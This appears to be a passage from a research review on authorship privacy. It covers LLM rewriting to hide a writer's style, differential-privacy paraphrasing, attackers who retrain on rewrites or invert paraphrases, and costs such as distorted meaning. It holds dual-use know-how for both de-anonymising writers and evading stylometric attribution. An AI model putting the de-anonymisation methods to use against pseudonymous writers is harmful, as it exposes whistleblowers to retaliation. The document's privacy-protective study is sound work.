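Plain paraphrasing fails to hide some writers, so Shokri and colleagues tailored the request to the writer. They trained a simple verifier on countable features, such as punctuation marks and function words. They then computed each feature's SHAP value, which measures how much it pushes the verifier towards or away from attributing the text to the author. They took the feature with the largest average value and asked the model to paraphrase the text while moving that feature in the opposite direction. For one reviewer, that feature was the frequency of exclamation marks, so they asked the model to use fewer. Another reviewer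 used unusually few dashes, so they asked it to add some.

Both models could usually make the change, though they had trouble with features such as the share of nouns. The table gives the simple verifier's average F1. A lower score means the author is better hidden.

| Texts | Original | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, tailored | Llama, plain | Llama, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business reviews | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
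| Film reviews | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Blog posts | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Tailoring helped in five of the six comparisons, but usually only a little. This isn't surprising, since it targets a single habit and the verifier can still use the others. Shokri and colleagues conclude that tailoring also made the results more even across writers, but this is convincing only for Llama. For GPT-4, the statistical evidence that writers fall into two separate groups was slightly stronger after tailoring.

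Zhang and Zhang use SALA, the attribution agent they developed, to guide rewriting. SALA first tries to identify a news article's author and explains which features gave the author away. A model then rewrites the article using those explanations as instructions, which cover several habits at once and can include how the article is organised. With one suspected journalist, this lowered SALA's F1 from 0.827 to 0.561, not far above guessing, while plain paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.762. But SALA was used both to guide the rewrites and to test them, so the results don't show how well the rewrites would hide a journalist from a different attacker.

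The method in *I Am No One* needs no attacker at all. A small language model reads five of the author's texts and writes a short profile covering sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The same model then rewrites a new text and suppresses whatever the profile mentions. For the nurse, the profile might note the confiding openings, asides in brackets, semicolons and dry last lines. The rewritten paragraph could read:

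> Staffing was too low again on Tuesday night. Two nurses had eleven patients, which was unsafe. I called the site manager at 3 a.m., but no one came. The hospital in Cork where I trained would have closed beds. Here they stay open, and the records look more and more orderly.

| Cue in the original | After word replacement | After profile-guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly," as an opening | New word, same pattern | Gone |
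| "rang" | Gone | Gone |
| Dash, brackets and semicolon | Stay | Gone |
| "we'd" | Stays | Gone |
| Dry last line | Stays | Weaker |
| Order of the points | Stays | Stays |
| Tuesday, 3 a.m. and the numbers | Stay, but "night" is now "evening" | Stay |
| Training in Cork | Stays | Stays |

The second rewrite removes nearly everything LUAR could use. Both methods keep the facts on purpose because they have to preserve the meaning.

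Khan and colleagues report that profile-guided rewriting lowered an attribution program's F1 from 0.66 to 0.26 for ten bloggers and from 0.77 to 0.21 for nine people who reviewed businesses on Google. The profile contributed little to this drop, since asking the model only for a neutral style lowered F1 to 0.24 and 0.23. A plain paraphrase, with no mention of style, lowered it to 0.37 and 0.29. They found that the profile helped preserve more of the bloggers' content, which may be its main benefit.

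The choice of model mattered more. With another small model, MiniCPM, F1 was still 0.49 for the bloggers and 0.48 for the reviewers, though the rewrites stayed closer to the original meaning. Even the better model toned down the texts, changing a blogger's "article on human stupidity" into a piece about "human behavior patterns".

Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, found that models with stronger reasoning were better at concealing a writer's style but worse at imitating it. When they repeatedly had one model disguise a text and another imitate its author, the imitation gradually restored part of the original style.

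### Randomness with a guarantee

None of these methods can promise that a cleverer attacker won't see through the rewrite. Differential privacy offers a mathematical promise of that kind by adding a controlled amount of chance. A randomised rewriting program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two input texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in S)

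Whatever the program publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing from a different text. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the input at all, so it is perfectly private but useless.

Suppose the hospital thinks each of 25 employees is equally likely to have written a post, so the odds that the nurse wrote it are 1 to 24. If the nurse used a program with ε = 1, the published text can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.7. The probability that the hospital assigns to the nurse can therefore rise from 4% to at most about 10%. This limit holds for any method of analysis, including those not yet invented, and applies to clues from the text's facts as well as its style.

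DP-Prompt, which Utpala, Hooker and Chen introduced in 2023, obtains such a guarantee from an ordinary language model that paraphrases the text. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a score u and picks a token with a probability proportional to e^(u/T). The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. DP-Prompt first clips the scores so that they all lie within a range of width Δ. Replacing the input text can then change any score by at most Δ. That changes e^(u/T) for the chosen token by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T), and the total over all tokens, by which the model divides, by at most the same factor. The probability of picking a token therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). For a rewrite of n tokens, these factors multiply, which gives

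ε = 2nΔ ÷ T

The formula also shows how difficult it is to combine a strong guarantee with readable text. For a rewrite of 100 tokens with a score range of 10, reaching ε = 1 requires a temperature of 2,000. At that temperature, the highest-scoring token is only 0.5% more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring one, so the result is a list of random words. At a normal temperature of 1, the text is readable, but ε is 2,000, and the guarantee allows the odds to grow by a factor with more than 800 digits.

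Researchers therefore use budgets far above 1. Khan and colleagues compared several budgets on text from their ten bloggers. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a high value is a sign of garbled prose.

| Version | Attacker's F1 | Meaning similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 1.00 | 41 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 25 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 100 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 928 |
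| DP-Prompt, ε = 250 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 905 |
| Profile-guided rewriting | 0.26 | 0.70 | 42 |

The strictest setting hides the bloggers almost completely, but the text it produces is barely readable. The next strictest setting hardly hides them. One blog post in the comparison mentioned an article, continued an earlier discussion and asked readers for design ideas. At ε = 100, the rewrite kept only the design request.

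Even the strictest budget, ε = 25, gives a very weak formal guarantee. The permitted factor is about 72 billion, more than enough to single out one person from the whole world. The bloggers were well hidden at that setting because the text was garbled, not because of the guarantee. In the same comparison, paraphrasing with ordinary random sampling and no guarantee gave an F1 of 0.47 to 0.53, so it hid the bloggers better than DP-Prompt did at ε = 100.

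Privacy budgets also add up across posts, so if the nurse publishes 30 posts with ε = 1 each, the guarantee for the whole blog weakens to ε = 30. The guarantee also doesn't cover information the program doesn't process, such as the time of posting or the nurse's earlier, unprotected posts.

A rewriting program can get more use out of a privacy budget by offering a weaker guarantee. *Author Obfuscation Using Generalised Differential Privacy* (2018) uses a version of differential privacy in which the permitted factor grows with the distance between the two texts. Two complaints about staffing would then have to be nearly indistinguishable after rewriting, while a complaint and a recipe could remain easy to tell apart. This lets the program keep the subject of a text, but the protection depends on how the developer measures distance. If the measure places two nurses' complaints far apart because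 one mentions Cork, that difference may still show after rewriting.

A tool may also apply differential privacy to only one of its steps. Ma and colleagues use random noise when their program scores several general restatements of a post to choose one. They state that the privacy guarantee covers only this scoring step, not the chosen restatement or the text that the account publishes.

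## Testing whether a rewritten text still gives its author away

Studies of rewriting tools usually report how far a tool lowers one program's accuracy. If a program recognised nine in ten of the nurse's posts before rewriting and two in ten afterwards, the tool has removed something that program relied on, but the hospital may use a program that relies on something else.

Shokri and colleagues trained three verification programs for each of their 25 writers, and these often gave different results for the same paraphrased texts. Two used the same measurements of style. One combined them by logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight, and the other by XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees. The third program was the language model BERT. All three had F1 scores of at least 0.84 on the original texts of the writers in the table below, which gives the scores after GPT-4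 paraphrased those texts.

| Writer | XGBoost | Logistic regression | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business reviewer | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Another business reviewer | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| A film reviewer | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Someone testing only with XGBoost would have concluded that the first reviewer's disguise was perfect, but logistic regression, using the same measurements, still identified many of the texts.

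A study's conclusion can also depend on how it measures success. Patel and colleagues call their program's drop in accuracy on paraphrased prompts, from 64.2% to 42.9%, a catastrophic failure, but 42.9% is still far above the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing. In the same test, the ROC-AUC for verification fell from 0.60 to 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A reader who saw only that figure would think paraphrasing had hidden everyone. The two results differ partly because the search used a trained classifier, while verification only compared vectors.

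Patel and colleagues also tried lighter changes. Replacing up to 30% of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms left accuracy at 64.1%. Substituting lookalike letters from other alphabets, which worked well in Dilworth's test on a single essay, lowered it only to 56.4% at the highest rate tested.

### Attackers who expect rewriting

An adaptive attacker suspects that the writer used a rewriting tool and adjusts the attribution method to account for it. For example, the attacker can run known texts by every candidate through the same tool and train the attribution program on the results. The program then learns which of each person's habits survive rewriting.

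In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 15 bloggers, using 80 posts from each for training and 20 for testing. They used two rewriting tools, Mutant-X and DS-PAN. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules, such as expanding contractions and deleting text in brackets. The table shows the percentage of posts that the program attributed correctly. Random guessing would score 6.7%.

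| Program trained on | Original posts | DS-PAN rewrites | Mutant-X rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN rewrites | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X rewrites | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Rewrites from both tools | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Both kinds of rewrite and originals | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

Mutant-X lowered the ordinary program's accuracy by 32 percentage points, and training on Mutant-X's output restored 31 of them. Such training helped less against DS-PAN, probably because DS-PAN changes more of the text, but its rewrites were also less similar to the originals.

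An attacker who guesses the wrong tool gains less. Training on DS-PAN's output helped against Mutant-X, but training on Mutant-X's output did not help against DS-PAN. An attacker who doesn't know whether the writer used a tool can train on all three kinds of text, as in the last row. That program was right 61 to 69% of the time on each kind, but training this way lowered its accuracy on ordinary posts by ten points.

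Both tools are older than today's chat models, and 15 candidates is a small pool, so the percentages may not apply to the nurse. The method should still work in principle against any tool the attacker can also use. A hospital with emails from 25 staff could have a popular chat model rewrite each one several times to capture the variation in its output.

The attacker also needs to know which texts to treat as rewritten. In 2020, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan could recognise text rewritten by the tools of the time because it read awkwardly. Chat models write smoothly, but they have their own style. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that ChatGPT's paraphrasing moved every tested author's texts towards ChatGPT's usual style.

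Current models are good at recognising text that an AI has rewritten. In a test by Desai and colleagues on 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 81% of the texts where a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas, and it mislabelled none of the fully human texts. Some of the polished texts differed from the originals by only a few words, so the figure for complete rewrites is probably higher.

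Zhai and colleagues suggested that attackers might one day tell which tool a writer had used. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it rarely named the exact model. Those models had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces from short instructions, so the result may not hold for a blog post that a model has only rewritten. If it does hold, the hospital would know which company's models to train against.

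Detecting that a post was rewritten mainly helps an attacker decide when to use the retrained program. It does not reveal who wrote the post, and many people have a chat model polish their writing for ordinary reasons.

### Reversing a paraphrase

An attacker may also try to restore the original wording. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, trained a language model on pairs of original texts and paraphrases to recover the original from its paraphrase. In one example, a paraphraser had changed "segmenting brain tumors from MRI scans" to "separating brain tumours from MR images", and the model restored the original phrase.

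The method was built to catch machine-written text that someone has paraphrased to avoid detection. A separate program first checks whether a text looks paraphrased, and if it does, the model tries to reverse the paraphrasing. On Reddit comments, this raised the average ROC-AUC of seven detectors from 0.61 to 0.75. The method also worked on text from paraphrasing models that were not used in its training.

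Text written by a person proved much harder to recover, because a language model is worse at predicting a person's wording than another model's. The nurse's blog would therefore be a difficult case. There is also a limit that no such program can overcome. If drafts by two different nurses would become exactly the same rewritten sentence, nothing in that sentence shows which draft it came from. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

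I(author; restored text) ≤ I(author; rewritten text)

Here I(a; b) is the amount of information that b gives about a. The restored text cannot contain more evidence about the author than the rewritten one. Restoration can still help an attacker whose program works only on ordinary prose, because it may put the remaining evidence into a form the program can use. It should help less if the program was already trained on rewritten text.

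### Averages that hide individual writers

The average result for Shokri and colleagues' 25 writers combines two very different outcomes. After GPT-4 paraphrased their texts, the BERT verifier's F1 was still at least 0.72 for 16 writers but had fallen below 0.2 for six, with only three in between.

A different tool may work better for a particular writer. For one film reviewer, F1 was 0.72 after GPT-4's rewriting and zero after Llama's. For one business reviewer, it was 0.05 after GPT-4's and 0.65 after Llama's. But for 11 of the 25 writers, F1 was at least 0.67 whichever model did the rewriting.

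The bloggers in the retraining experiment differed just as much. Zhai and colleagues' program correctly attributed every DS-PAN rewrite of one blogger's writing, even before retraining, but never more than 35% of the rewrites of another's, even after training on DS-PAN's output. To know whether a tool works for the nurse, someone has to test it on the nurse's writing.

### Thirty lightly protected posts

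Even when a tool hides who wrote each post, a program can sometimes identify the blog's author by combining many posts. Suppose, as before, that the similarity scores of same-author and different-author pairs form two bell curves of equal width, and that rewriting reduces the distance between their centres from one standard deviation to 0.3. A program that compares single posts then has a ROC-AUC of only 0.58, not much better than guessing. But if small traces of the nurse's style remain in every post, averaging the scores of 30 independent posts multiplies the separation by √30, or about 5.5, to 1.6 standard deviations. This raises the ROC-AUC to 0.88, higher than the 0.76 for a single post without rewriting.

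Ma and colleagues designed their August 2026 method for this problem. The first steps described earlier produce several candidate versions of each post. The method then chooses among them based on the account as a whole.

The program divides an account's posts into two bundles and provisionally picks a version of each post. It then goes through the posts one at a time, tries each alternative and computes an authorship embedding for the whole bundle. Each alternative gets the score

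α × (similarity to the account's other bundle) − (1 − α) × (similarity to the closest bundles by other people)

The weight α is a number between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. Suppose α is 0.5. If a version gives a similarity of 0.80 between the two bundles and 0.60 to the crowd, it scores 0.10. Another version with similarities of 0.70 and 0.66 scores 0.02, so the program chooses that one. When several versions have nearly equal scores, the program chooses the one that makes the two bundles' character n-grams least similar.

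Ma and colleagues tested the method on 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. The attacker received one rewritten bundle of posts and had to find the other bundle by the same person. Each bundle contained 16 posts. The table compares the better of two versions of the method with JAMDEC, which filters many candidate rewrites, and with Bao and Carpuat's reward-trained model. Lower figures mean better protection.

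| Test | Ma and colleagues | JAMDEC | Bao and Carpuat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, mean reciprocal rank | 0.398 | 0.547 | 0.927 |
| Blogs, recall at 8 | 61.4% | 83.6% | 94.0% |
| Reddit, ROC-AUC of the main verifier | 0.641 | 0.814 | 0.926 |
| Reddit, ROC-AUC of an independent verifier | 0.716 | 0.901 | 0.842 |

The method clearly did better than tools that treat each post separately. When the researchers removed the joint selection step, the accounts became easier to link but text quality hardly changed. Much of the benefit therefore comes from that step.

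Even so, the protection weakened as the number of posts in each bundle grew. With one Reddit post per bundle, recall at 8 (the share of searches that placed the right person among the first eight) was 2.9%, no better than guessing among 250 people. With 16 blog posts per bundle, it was 61%. Without any protection, eight Reddit posts per bundle were enough for a recall of 100%.

The main attack on the Reddit and blog accounts used LUAR, which the method also uses to choose among rewritten versions, so the test was partly against a known attacker. The method still came out ahead against an independent verifier (last row of the table), which addresses that objection. Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

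The main test also differs from the nurse's situation because both of its bundles had gone through the tool, while the hospital would compare the rewritten blog with articles the nurse has already published unchanged. A second test, on 500 journalists, is closer to the nurse's case because the attacker had to match rewritten tweets with original news articles, or the reverse. With the stronger version of the method, the attacker's recall at 8 was between 5.0 and 7.5%, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

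The method is less practical for a blog that already exists, because it chooses all the versions together and the nurse cannot recall posts that readers have already copied. Making the blog more like other people's writing may also lead someone to attribute it to one of them, a risk that Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

### How disguise, imitation and verification interact

An attacker might also use a language model to imitate the suspected author and so recover some of the disguised style. Nguyen and colleagues studied how disguise, imitation and verification affect one another, using speeches by three US presidents, posts by five Quora users and essays by three people who were not public figures.

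In one test, a verifier had to judge whether an author had written an original text, using only altered texts as samples of that author's writing. When the samples were disguises by DeepSeek-V3, it was right 51 to 62% of the time, depending on the collection and on whether the models received personal details about the author. When they were imitations by Gemini 2.0, it was right 69 to 89% of the time. The imitations therefore preserved much more of what the verifier relied on.

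Verification errors also affect the other two tasks, imitation and disguise. The researchers mixed ten texts by an author with ten by other people, had a model pick out the author's, and used the chosen texts as examples for both tasks. The most accurate model, o3-mini, had a precision of 67% on the speeches, so about a third of the texts it chose were by other people. When a model chose more texts by other people, the resulting imitations and disguises differed more from those based only on the author's own texts. Similarly, an attacker who wrongly adds a stranger's account to the nurse's profile makes later comparisons less reliable.

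When the researchers alternated imitation and disguise for five rounds, imitation restored less of the author's style in later rounds, and disguise remained stronger.

This is only weak evidence that an attacker can undo a disguise. The imitating model had five genuine samples, so it could copy the style from them without recovering anything from the disguised text. It might make a stranger's text look like the author's just as easily. The instructions were also to continue each text rather than rewrite it, which may help explain why speeches about Iraq, jobs and health care turned into general talk of progress and resilience.

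The disguises generally worked better when the models did not receive personal details about the author, such as sex and academic background. The researchers suggest that these details keep the disguising model closer to the author's style and help the imitating model reconstruct it. Writers therefore have little reason to give such details to a rewriting tool.

### Paraphrasing against a model that knows the writer

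To test paraphrasing against chat models that name writers from memory, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the style less identifiable without changing the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to identify the writer from each rewrite, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both models | about 41% | about 15% |
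| Public peer reviews | Both models | 21 to 24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers on language technology | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting prevented nearly two-thirds of the correct identifications for private reviews but only about a tenth for papers. It also did little to hide well-known authors. Of 34 stories by authors Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

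The researchers did not run this test on Fable 5.2, which correctly attributed 31% of the original Reddit comments. If paraphrasing reduced its accuracy by the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, it would still attribute about 19% correctly, more than Opus 5.5 did without paraphrasing. A newer model could thus cancel the benefit of a rewrite the nurse has already published.

The difference between reviews and papers probably arises because a paper describes its authors' own research, which can identify them and which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. A reviewer comments on someone else's research, so once the phrasing has changed, the text may contain little that identifies the reviewer.

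Even in fiction, content can help identify an author. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, and its explanation cited fragmentary sentences combined with a menacing family theme. A paraphraser can rewrite the fragments as full sentences, but removing the menace would change the story.

The information that a text gives about its author divides into two parts:

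I(author; text) = I(author; content) + I(author; style, given the content)

A perfect style-hiding tool removes all the identifying information in a text's style but leaves the information in its content unchanged. Suppose the content of the nurse's blog provides 12 bits. That would narrow 490 million English speakers only to about 120,000, but it is more than enough to single out one of the hospital's 500 staff.

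### A test on the nurse's posts

The nurse can test a rewriting tool before publishing anything. The test needs texts by other people to compare with the nurse's signed articles. The Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection of posts by 19,320 bloggers, would supply most of a pool of 20,000 authors, though recent writing by health workers would make the test more realistic. The programs should run on the nurse's own computer, because uploading the blog and the signed articles to the same online service would create a record connecting them.

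For each test, an attribution program sorts the 20,000 people by how similar their writing is to the blog, and the nurse notes the rank of the signed articles. A rank that looks safe in a large pool may not be safe on the hospital's shortlist of 25. If the 24 colleagues resemble random members of the pool, the probability that none of them ranks above the nurse is about

(1 − (rank − 1) ÷ 19,999)²⁴

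All the ranks in the table are invented.

| Text tested | Rank among 20,000 | Chance of coming first among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One original post | 3 | over 99% |
| The same post, rewritten | 410 | 61% |
| The rewritten post, second program | 60 | 93% |
| All 30 rewritten posts pooled | 12 | 99% |
| All 30 pooled, retrained program | 4 | over 99% |

A baseline rank of 3 for a single original post means that style alone could expose the nurse, so rewriting is worth the effort. If the rank were around 10,000, the nurse should test all the original posts together before ruling out style as a risk.

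A rank of 410 after rewriting would keep the nurse out of the first 20 results that a stranger might read. It would not protect the nurse from the hospital, because the nurse would still be the most likely of the hospital's 25 candidates to rank first. One rank may be luck, so the nurse should repeat the test on other posts and with fresh rewrites, and pay most attention to the posts that still rank high.

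The second program must not have helped produce the rewrites, and it should use different evidence from the first. If the rewriting tool used LUAR, a program based on character n-grams or hand-chosen features is a good choice. A fall from 410 with the first program to 60 with the second would mean that the tool had partly adapted to the first. The nurse should then find out which habits the second program still detects and edit those by hand, or try another tool.

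With all posts pooled, the blog is at rank 12, almost as exposed as a single original post. The nurse should therefore not publish the 30 rewrites under one name. A method that chooses versions for the whole account might do better, as might publishing fewer posts, but either would need the same pooled test.

**Reading for facts.** A language model on the nurse's computer reads all 30 posts and lists what they reveal about the writer. The nurse then estimates how many of the hospital's staff fit the whole list. If only three do, changing the style will not help much, and the nurse should remove details or make them vaguer until many more people fit. Even a short list does not prove that the posts are safe, because a colleague may recognise an incident that the model had no reason to list.

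To simulate an attacker who retrains on the tool's output, the nurse puts other people's texts through the same tool, trains the attribution program on the results and searches for the pooled blog again. This takes some programming skill, so the nurse may need help from someone trustworthy. A rank of 4 would mean the tool offers almost no protection from an attacker who guesses which one the nurse used. The nurse should then assume that the hospital can make the match, and publish only if being identified would be acceptable. If the rank stayed in the thousands, the disguise would have passed a demanding test, but even a rank of 2,000 would give the nurse about an 8% chance of coming first on the hospital's shortlist, twice the chance from random guessing.

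## What hiding one's style costs, and what else can protect a writer

A rewritten post can pass all these tests and still be worse than the original. The tool may have changed what the post claims, and the nurse may have sent the draft to a company that a court can order to hand it over. Other measures protect a writer without changing the prose, though many depend on platforms, AI companies or employers.

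### Changed meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after an expert commented on their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three of the cheaper commercial models and used embeddings to compare the revisions. The students' revisions shifted the meaning a little, in various directions. The models shifted it much further and mostly in one direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

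One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. While editing the text for grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps". A similar mistake in a post about a drug error could put the blame on the wrong person.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) found much less damage. The team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts ranging from Reddit stories to research abstracts, and 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95. But reversing one comparison hardly changes the score for a whole text, and the embedding model they used tends to give fairly high scores even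 to unrelated texts. The nurse should therefore check a rewrite against the draft sentence by sentence, starting with numbers, negatives and words such as "perhaps".

Models can also weaken an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chat model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without firm opinions may have used it more. Still, a nurse's complaint about unsafe staffing would be of little use if it took no side, even if it hid who wrote it.

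### Lost voice

Many writing assistants learn to sound like their user from the user's earlier texts. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested how well this works when those texts have been stripped of identifying signals. For each of 250 Twitter users, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the user's past tweets and had it reword another tweet to suit that user. Two other models then judged whether this version or a human-written one suited the user better.

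When Claude learned from the original tweets, its version won 49.7% of the time, so the judges could hardly tell the two versions apart. Arefin and Hammad then had Claude rewrite the past tweets, replacing slang with formal prose and making personal details and cultural references vaguer. When Claude learned from the rewritten tweets, its version won only 13.0% of the time (3.6% with one judge and 22.4% with the other), even though the judges thought that 94.8% of the rewritten histories kept their original context. In a small check with 15 people, a third preferred Claude's version before the tweets were rewritten and nobody did afterwards.

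Arefin and Hammad conclude that the features that make a text sound like its author are the same ones that identify the author. That is plausible, but they did not try to identify anyone. They also removed personal details along with style, so the drop may not be due to style alone. Their method still left details of personal life in 48% of the histories, down from 82%. Many users would therefore have lost most of their voice and still revealed facts about themselves.

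The loss may matter less to the nurse than to a novelist, although readers who came for the dry last lines may stop reading. Judging by the first half of the experiment, an assistant that has learned from the nurse's emails may also put the nurse's style back into the blog, so the nurse should not use one that remembers earlier conversations.

### Looking machine-made

Current models recognise most AI-rewritten text and rarely mislabel human writing as AI prose. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon mislabelled only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. A reader who runs such a check on the nurse's rewritten blog therefore has good reason to believe the result.

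An AI label can hurt a writer who has done nothing wrong. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and the author had to be cleared of misconduct. A hospital could make the same accusation to suggest that the incidents on the blog were made up. A careful reader could find evidence against this, because models can also judge where a text's ideas came from. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. Few readers will run such a check, so the nurse might state on the blog that a program rewrites the posts to protect their author. This would give an attacker little information that a detector wouldn't.

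### Who else sees the draft

To have a company's chat model rewrite a post, the nurse must send the company the original draft, usually from an account with a name or payment card attached. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of sensitive ChatGPT conversations that "we could be required to produce that" in a lawsuit. If the hospital obtained such a record, it would not need stylometry, because the model's reply would match the published post almost word for word and the account would identify the nurse.

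Services that pass on prompts without the user's name remove the account from that record but leave the draft in it. The hospital could then compare the original wording with staff emails, and the rewriting would not protect the nurse. The nurse also has to trust the service. Encrypted computation can keep even the AI company from reading a prompt, but according to Pham and colleagues, such methods are either too slow for normal use or limited to certain models.

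A model that runs on the nurse's own computer avoids all this because the draft never leaves the machine. The drawback is that the model has to be smaller, and small models vary a lot in how well they hide a writer. In the tests by Khan and colleagues described earlier, one hid bloggers far better than another. It also matters who owns the computer, since a hospital laptop may record what staff type.

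### Suspicion of someone else

A writer who copies a real person's style chooses who will get the blame. A neutral rewrite can also shift suspicion unintentionally. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess authors' traits from their texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. The programs' F1 scores fell by about 0.06 on average but generally stayed above chance. For gender, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.62, while random guessing scores about 0.50.

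In the new mistakes, rewritten texts more often looked like the work of someone older, male and politically liberal, and less often like that of someone with high empathy. If the hospital tried to guess the blogger's age and sex from the prose, it might suspect an older man on the same ward. These results come from older models, and current ones may skew guesses differently. The nurse can at least avoid asking for a rewrite in a colleague's style, and can check whether a rewrite resembles the writing of someone on the shortlist.

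### Does everyone's editing give everyone cover?

If most people let the same few models polish their writing, individual styles should become harder to tell apart. Sourati and colleagues tested this by having the three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT, then scoring each text's complexity with a combined measure. The variance of the scores, or how widely they spread around the average, fell by 21 to 50% depending on the model and the source, except that abstracts varied slightly more after Llama 3 corrected their grammar. Variance also fell in newly published stories, local news and abstracts after ChatGPT's release, although other changes in those years may have contributed.

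One argument for editing a blog with AI is that the result stands out less now that so much other web text is AI-generated. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the better-quality web text from August 2026. They also found that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the journal reviews that a detector labelled human, 24% of those it labelled mixed and 3.5% of those it labelled AI. That gap probably overstates the benefit of editing with AI, because the reviewers who used AI may have been less well known, and AI may have supplied their opinions as well as their prose.

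Smaller differences between texts do not necessarily make authors harder to identify. Halving the variance reduces the typical distance from the average by only 29%. If editing moved every writer the same proportion of the way towards the average, their order would stay the same, and a program could rescale the measurements to restore the differences. An attacker needs the differences between people to be large compared with the differences among one person's texts. Sourati and colleagues measured the spread of all texts together, so both kinds of difference may have shrunk. Editing hides a writer effectively only when it scrambles or erases their habits, and the retraining experiments with older tools suggest that many habits survive.

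The opposing worry is that people who don't edit will stand out. Suppose the nurse uses brackets more than about 98% of writers do, which on a bell curve is two standard deviations above the average. In a pool of 20,000, about 455 people use them at least that much. If everyone else edits and the variance in bracket use halves, the nurse is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and only about 47 people still use brackets that much. If only half of the others edit, about 250 people still use them that much.

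Both arguments can be right because they concern different people. Editing with AI gives some protection to the writers who do it, mainly against attackers who haven't adjusted their methods. It also makes everyone else a little easier to find, though nobody has yet measured this effect in a real search. A writer who never uses AI should probably not rely on blending in with other writers.

### What writers can do without rewriting

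Keeping the subjects and personal details in pseudonymous writing separate from those in signed writing protects against searches by fact, which a change of style does not. The film experiment by Lermen and colleagues showed that people are much easier to link when they mention more of the same things in both places. The nurse can leave out of the blog anything that also appears in the signed articles or that colleagues know from conversation, such as the beekeeping and the training in Cork. If a detail is necessary, a vague version is better than a false one, because a reader who catches one invention may doubt the rest.

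Posting less under one name limits how much evidence an attacker can combine. In the earlier calculation, rewriting left only a faint trace of style in each post, but pooling 30 posts still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.88. If the nurse divided those posts equally among six names, the five posts under each name would give 0.68. However, posts under different names must not share facts, or a search could link the names again. Readers also have little reason to trust a name with only five posts.

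Deleting old text helps against an attacker who arrives later and has no copy, but it doesn't remove the text from archives or screenshots, or undo what models have already learned from it. Training spreads what a model learns from a text across billions of weights, so there is no separate entry to erase. A future model's training data may leave out the deleted posts if its developer collects web pages again, but not if the developer reuses an older collection. The nurse also can't delete articles that journals have published or emails on the hospital's server. Deleting a lot of writing just after the blog appears might attract attention.

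### What platforms and AI companies can do

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly programs can request user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk downloads. They did not test these measures, which would probably hinder people who collect data in bulk more than harassers or governments. If a forum let a program read 1,000 accounts a day, collecting the 89,000 in their LinkedIn experiment would take three months. A harasser who suspects 50 accounts could read them all in an afternoon, and a government could wait or order the platform to hand over the data. Limits also hinder researchers who look for networks of fake accounts, and they don't affect copies that others already have.

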